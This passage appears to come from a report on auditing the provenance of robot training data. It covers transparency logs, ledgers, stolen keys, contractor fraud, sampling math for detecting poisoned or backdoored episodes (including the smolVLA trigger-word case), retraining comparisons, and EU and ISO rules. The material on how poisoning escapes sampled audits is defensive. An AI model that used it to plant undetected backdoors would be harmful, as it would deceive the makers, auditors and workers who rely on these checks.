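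A transparency log is a public hash tree that only grows. The operator regularly publishes a new signed root, and anyone can check that the new tree still contains all the old entries in the same order. People can compare roots to find out whether the operator has shown them different trees. A developer can also search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make, which would suggest that somebody has stolen its key or broken into its account.

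Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, ties each signature to an identity, such as an account or an automated build process, and records it in a public log called Rekor. Microsoft uses Sigstore for its open-source toolkit for developing robots. Microsoft's *Release Verification* says a successful check confirms that an authorised process built the file, that the public log has an entry for the signature, and that nobody has changed the file since. The instructions cover software releases, but a developer could log the root of a dataset or the hash of a policy in the same way.

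Liphardt (2025), in *How do you trust a robot you've never met?*, writes that when robots from his company OpenMind start up, they download "immutable guardrails like Asimov's Laws" from the Ethereum blockchain. This lets the public read the rules and, because a blockchain has no single operator, makes it hard for OpenMind to change them secretly. A signed file in a transparency log would make the rules just as public. Storing the rules on a blockchain doesn't show that a robot obeys them. A rule against harming people is useful only if the robot can predict which movements would cause harm, and the blockchain doesn't help with that.

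Shared ledgers make more sense when the parties have reasons to distrust one another. Suppose three rival companies run robots in one warehouse, and two robots from different companies collide. Each robot's owner would benefit from a log that blamed the other robot, and no company wants a competitor to keep the only copy. If every robot posts the latest hash of its log to a shared ledger once a minute, no company can rewrite the records from earlier minutes without being detected. At 32 bytes a hash, each robot adds about 46 kilobytes a day.

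Three companies could get the same protection by sending their hashes to one another and keeping what they receive. A blockchain becomes more useful when hundreds of companies join and leave, or when some of them might collude. In either system, a company could still rewrite the records made since its last posting until it posts again. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian for only seven seconds, so a robot near people should post more often than once a minute, and immediately after any impact.

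Posting the readings themselves, as Levin proposes, would require much more storage. A modest camera with 640 by 480 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 28 megabytes a second before compression, or 100 gigabytes an hour. If ten participants each kept a full copy, they would need a terabyte in total for each hour of video from one camera. A practical system would therefore put only hashes on the ledger. But a company could then delete the video after an accident, leaving a hash that shows a recording existed but not what it contained.

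A ledger also preserves false readings along with true ones. If the arm's camera has slipped three centimetres, ten thousand computers can agree on what it recorded, but the recorded position of every block will still be wrong. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, acknowledge a similar limit in their system for authorising robots' actions. They note that labelling each piece of information with its source doesn't show whether the information is correct, and that a signature on a robot's mission doesn't prove that the mission is safe or correctly written.

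A permanent record can still help an engineer who discovers the slipped camera months later, because it shows that nobody has altered the recordings since. But a transparency log, or even an ordinary signed log with outside checkpoints, would show the same thing.

### When the signer is dishonest or the key is stolen

Someone who steals a recorder's private key can sign invented episodes that pass every check. If all 10,000 robots in a fleet shared one signing key, as Unitree's robots shared a key for Wi-Fi set-up, a thief could extract it from one robot and forge recordings from any of the others. If each robot had its own key, the thief could forge recordings only from the robot whose key was stolen.

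Revoking a stolen key also casts doubt on the genuine recordings that the device made before the theft. If somebody steals the key in May and the owner notices in July, the thief can sign an episode in June and date it to March. If the owner had posted the hash of every genuine episode to an outside log on the day of recording, a checker could keep the episodes logged before May and reject the rest. Without such a log, the owner may have to discard everything the device signed.

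An insider may be able to sabotage a model without stealing anything. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A company can require two people to sign each dataset and each new set of weights, so that one dishonest employee can't release either alone. This protection fails if the second person approves files without opening them, which is likely when there are thousands to approve. It also doesn't protect outsiders from a dishonest company, since both signers work for it.

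A contractor can cheat without altering any files. Suppose a robot maker pays for demonstrations from 20 homes, and the contractor records all of them in one kitchen, changing the crockery and moving the table between sessions. The cameras are genuine, the timestamps are correct, and the hash tree matches, but the data lacks the variety of homes that improved π0.5's performance in unfamiliar ones. Signed location data might expose this, although satellite positioning works badly indoors and a cheap transmitter can imitate its signals. The maker would probably learn more by comparing the walls and windows in the videos, or by visiting a few of the addresses.

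## What an independent audit of robot data could establish

A robot maker that visited its contractor's 20 addresses would be auditing its own data on a small scale. Buyers, insurers and regulators usually can't do this themselves, so they may want an auditor who works for neither the maker nor the contractor. How much that auditor can establish depends on what the maker lets them see.

| Step | What the auditor compares | Access needed |
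|---|---|---|
| Identify the dataset | The declared episodes with those that produced the weights | The dataset and its signed manifest, the training record, and saved copies of the policy |
| Trace a sample | Episodes with the places, devices and people named as their sources | Original files, device serial numbers, operators' schedules and the sites |
| Check accuracy | Recorded times and positions with independent measurements | The robots and cameras that made the recordings, and their calibration files |
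| Train again | A policy trained on everything with one trained without the suspect episodes | The training program, the starting model, computing time and a test robot |
| Check behaviour in use | The maker's claims with what customers' robots did | Operating logs, incident reports, and counts of attempts and remote takeovers |

### Which dataset trained the policy

Before choosing which episodes to inspect, the auditor should ask the maker to sign the root of the dataset's hash tree, which commits the maker to an exact list of episodes. If the auditor chose first, the maker could repair those episodes before building the tree. The auditor should choose at random, using a number the maker could not have predicted.

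Attested training would show that these episodes produced the weights. Without it, the auditor can ask for copies of the policy saved during training and repeat the training from one copy to the next using the declared data. If the maker had mixed in another large dataset, the result should differ noticeably from the later copy. GPU rounding also causes small differences, so the auditor has to run the same stretch twice to learn how large they normally are.

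Repeating only some stretches of the training run takes much less computation than repeating all of it, but it can miss a small addition to the data. If the run consists of 100 stretches and the auditor repeats five, the auditor has a 95% chance of missing extra episodes used in only one stretch.

### From the file back to the room

To trace an episode, the auditor asks for the original camera file, identifies the device that signed it, checks the operator's schedule for that day and perhaps visits the room. If the episode was generated, the auditor traces it to a source image and a world model. If it came from a public collection, the auditor may be able to trace it only to a username.

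The auditor should also start from a day's schedule or an arm's motor hours and check whether the dataset contains the episodes that should exist, because a sample drawn from the dataset can't include deleted failures.

According to Mondaq's *Robotic Training And Personal Data*, a movement path or grip-force reading may become personal data once a session code or shift roster links it to a worker, even if faces are blurred. The auditor needs those links, so the maker must have a lawful reason to share them.

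Accuracy is harder to check afterwards because the block is no longer on the table, but the auditor can examine the equipment. Filming a display showing hundredths of a second would reveal the 0.2-second clock error from the block-and-tray example. Placing a block at measured points would reveal a camera that had slipped three centimetres. However, these tests only measure the equipment as it is on the day of the audit. If somebody has remounted the camera since the recording, the auditor can't tell where it used to point.

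It is better to take independent measurements during the recording. *The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of robot training grounds in Abu Dhabi, including one for household tasks, that use external reference measurements to validate recordings. The researchers have not yet run controlled tests of how much this improves learning.

### How many episodes to inspect

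Nobody can trace every episode in a large collection, so the auditor has to decide how many to sample. The poisoned dataset in the smolVLA experiment had 323 episodes, of which 3 were bad. If an inspector watches 100 at random, 223 remain unwatched, and the chance that all three bad episodes are among them is

223/323 × 222/322 × 221/321 ≈ 0.33

The inspector therefore has a 67% chance of watching at least one bad episode. The same calculation gives the other sample sizes, including those for a collection as large as LeRobot's.

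| Episodes in the dataset | Bad episodes | Random sample | Chance that the sample includes a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | 3 | 100 | 67% |
| 323 | 3 | 204 | 95% |
| 22,900 | 229 (1%) | 299 | 95% |
| 22,900 | 3 | About 14,500 | 95% |

At two minutes an episode, inspecting 299 would take about ten hours, and inspecting 14,500 would take twelve weeks of full-time work.

All these figures assume that the inspector recognises every bad episode they watch. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the sample has to grow from 299 to about 600. With three bad episodes among 323, even an inspector who watched all 323 would then have only an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of noticing any bad ones.

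A random sample works well for estimating how common a fault is. If 6 of 299 episodes have the wrong instruction, the true share is probably between about 0.7% and 4.3%, and a developer can decide whether that is tolerable. But a sample is a poor way to rule out poisoning. Even if none of the 299 episodes were poisoned, the whole collection could still contain more than 200 poisoned episodes, and three were enough for poisoning to work in the much smaller smolVLA dataset.

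An auditor looking for poisoning would do better to run simple programs on every episode to find motionless recordings or rare words in the instructions, then watch the episodes they flag. Contributor records can also narrow the search. LeRobot's community collection averages about 48 episodes per dataset, so watching every episode in 20 datasets from unfamiliar contributors would take about 32 hours. The auditor could still miss a trigger made of a common word.

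### Training again without the suspect episodes

To test whether any suspect episodes changed the robot's behaviour, the auditor trains one policy on all the data and another without those episodes, repeats both training runs several times, and tests the resulting policies on the same robot. If the suspect episodes share an odd word, the auditor needs to test each policy with and without that word, as in the smolVLA experiment.

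A few dozen trials would reveal a strong backdoor, because the robot would almost always fail when the trigger word appeared. A milder fault takes many more trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs about 390 trials of each policy, and more to allow for differences between training runs.

Retraining a large shared model may cost more than anyone will pay for an audit. Stapp (2026) warns in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?*, an article on automation contracts, that there is no straightforward way to measure one site's contribution to such a model or to make the model unlearn it. The auditor could train a smaller model instead, but it might respond differently to the same bad episodes. The comparison may also miss a backdoor in the starting model, because both policies would probably inherit it.

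### Checking claims against robots in use

Suppose a maker claims that its robot fails on 1% of picks, and a customer's logs show 30 failures in 2,000 picks. If the claim were true, the auditor would expect about 20 failures, and would see 30 or more only about 2% of the time. That is a good reason to doubt that the claim holds at this site, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be bad training data, a worn gripper or sunlight on the bin.

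The logs have to include every attempt, every remote takeover and the policy version. The auditor should choose which robots to examine, because otherwise the maker may supply logs only from its most successful sites. A buyer can make this comparison without seeing any training data, even if the maker refuses to share anything else.

### Law, certificates and advice

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of Article 10, the AI Act's main rule on data. Makers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for handling the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, the assumptions behind it, and any gaps that would prevent compliance. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose, and must take account of the setting where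 the system will work. The contractor who recorded 20 "homes" in one kitchen could therefore put the maker in breach, even though every file was genuine.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't mention hashes or signatures. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". Makers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but the list of what they must keep doesn't include the recordings, so an auditor who arrives in the sixth year may find only a description of the dataset. These duties will apply directly to AI in medical devices from August 2028, while machinery and cars come under their own laws.

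ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of voluntary international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 2 defines ways to measure properties such as accuracy, completeness and traceability. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, so an outside body can assess a company against them. Under the series, the company largely decides how accurate its data needs to be.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. Certification bodies audit companies against it. Its listed controls include a process for recording the provenance of data, though a company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. A certificate shows that the company had working procedures when the auditors visited, but its newest dataset could still contain poisoned episodes.

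The most concrete advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with its cybersecurity counterpart CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones, a signature from whoever makes each revision, and regular audits of training data. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it.

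Some of NSA's advice doesn't suit robot data well. For data collected from the web, it suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, but a robot demonstration normally has just one original recording. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results for language models suggest this may not work.

| Document | Status | What an outsider can assess |
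|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law for high-risk systems, from the dates set for each category | Whether the datasets meet the legal criteria |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Voluntary; Part 3 contains requirements that an outside body can assess | How the company measures and manages data quality |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary and certifiable | Whether the company has a working AI management system |
| Guidance from NSA, CISA and partners | Advice | Whatever the company has chosen to adopt |

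None of these documents is specific to robots. There doesn't seem to be a published standard for the provenance of robot training data, and it is unclear whether any committee is drafting one. According to Mondaq, industry standards tend to classify robots by function rather than by how developers train them. For now, a maker could adapt general tools such as those in RAND's *Data Provenance*, which include a machine-learning bill of materials, a structured list of the models and datasets in a system. But makers will probably keep their records differently, so auditors will have to learn each maker's system.

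### Secrets, undisclosed data and ownership

A maker may object that its demonstrations are its main asset and that the auditor could soon work for a rival. To limit this risk, the auditor can run much of the audit on the maker's own computers and leave with only the results. A hash-tree root reveals nothing useful about the recordings. Someone still has to watch some episodes and visit some sites, which requires a confidentiality agreement and some trust. Public authorities have more power than a private auditor because the AI Act gives them full access to a high-risk system's training data where their task requires it.

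In other cases the maker can't show the data because it never had it. Many robot policies start from a model that another company trained on undisclosed material. NSA recommends that such a company certify that its training data contained no known compromised data, but a company that had never looked for compromised data could honestly sign this. NSA considers it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods for filtering the data behind these models, and suggests that their developers publish evidence of how well their own filters work. The auditor can identify the starting model by its hash and test the finished policy, but the audit report should say that nobody checked the earlier training data.

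Contracts can also limit an audit. A factory may control the recordings made on its floor while the robot's maker controls the model, and neither may be free to show an auditor the other's part. Gomos (2026), in *The AI-Driven Evolution Of Robotics*, advises buyers to write audit rights into their contracts. Mondaq's *Who Is Liable When Robots Fail?* recommends that contracts also cover tamper-proof logs and procedures for changes, and says the chain of evidence for a learning system is often as valuable as its source code. Stapp wants contracts to allocate rights over source data, training, and site-specific models and their use. He reports that large buyers now negotiate over training rights and model ownership. A workshop with three robot arms probably has to accept the maker's terms.

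The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products some access to data, whatever the contract says. Carette (2026), in *The EU Data Act Now Applies*, includes robots among her examples of these products. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed so that users can easily get the data the products generate, according to Mondaq's *Who Holds The Data?* Agenda Digitale's *Macchinari connessi, il Data Act ridisegna il controllo sui dati industriali* stresses that the Act creates rights to access and share data, not ownership. A factory can, for example, send its machine's data to an independent repair shop, and could presumably send it to an auditor too.

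This would help the auditor check how the factory's own robot behaves in use, but it wouldn't provide the demonstrations from other sites that were used to train the policy. Stapp points out that the law often leaves the model itself under the vendor's control.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whom the maker chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

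Insurers or regulators could organise robot audits in the same way, collecting fees from makers and having a second auditor recheck perhaps 30 of the 299 sampled episodes. Rechecking would work best for faults that anyone can measure, such as a missing frame or a late clock, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a grasp was clumsy.

### Whether an audit is worth its cost

A manufacturer could reasonably argue that such audits would cost more than the harm they prevent. The poisoning studies report no attack on a robot outside research, a protective stop already limits injuries in many factories, and the money might do more good spent on extra trials. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament made a related argument, that another layer of oversight would bring burdensome duplication and costs for products that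 other laws already regulate. This is an objection to overlapping rules and doesn't show how much an audit would cost.

There seem to be no published figures for the cost of auditing a robot dataset, or for the losses such audits have prevented. Inspection time gives a rough idea of one part of the cost. Watching RoboMIND 2.0's 1,000 hours of recordings once, at normal speed, would take one person 25 forty-hour weeks, which is probably less time than the operators spent making the recordings.

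Whether an audit pays for itself also depends on how many robots share the policy. Suppose an audit costs €60,000 and has a 50% chance of catching a fault that would stop an arm for a day, at a cost of €20,000. For a single arm, the audit can't pay for itself, because the expected saving is only €10,000 even if the fault certainly exists. If the fault would stop 100 arms, the expected saving is €1 million multiplied by the chance that the fault exists, so the audit pays for itself if that chance is above 6%.

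Nobody knows how likely either poisoning or accidental errors are. The NSA reports that an attacker could poison one large web dataset for as little as $60, but the low cost doesn't show that such attacks are common. The accidental errors that Zerith and AMAP CV Lab found are better evidence that inspection finds real faults.

The calculation also leaves out the value of being able to explain an accident. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a worker. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. After a real injury, records that an auditor had asked for could save investigators months and might prevent another accident.

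Later audits should cost less if the maker keeps its signed manifests, because the auditor can skip unchanged episodes. Any new weights will still need testing on a real robot.
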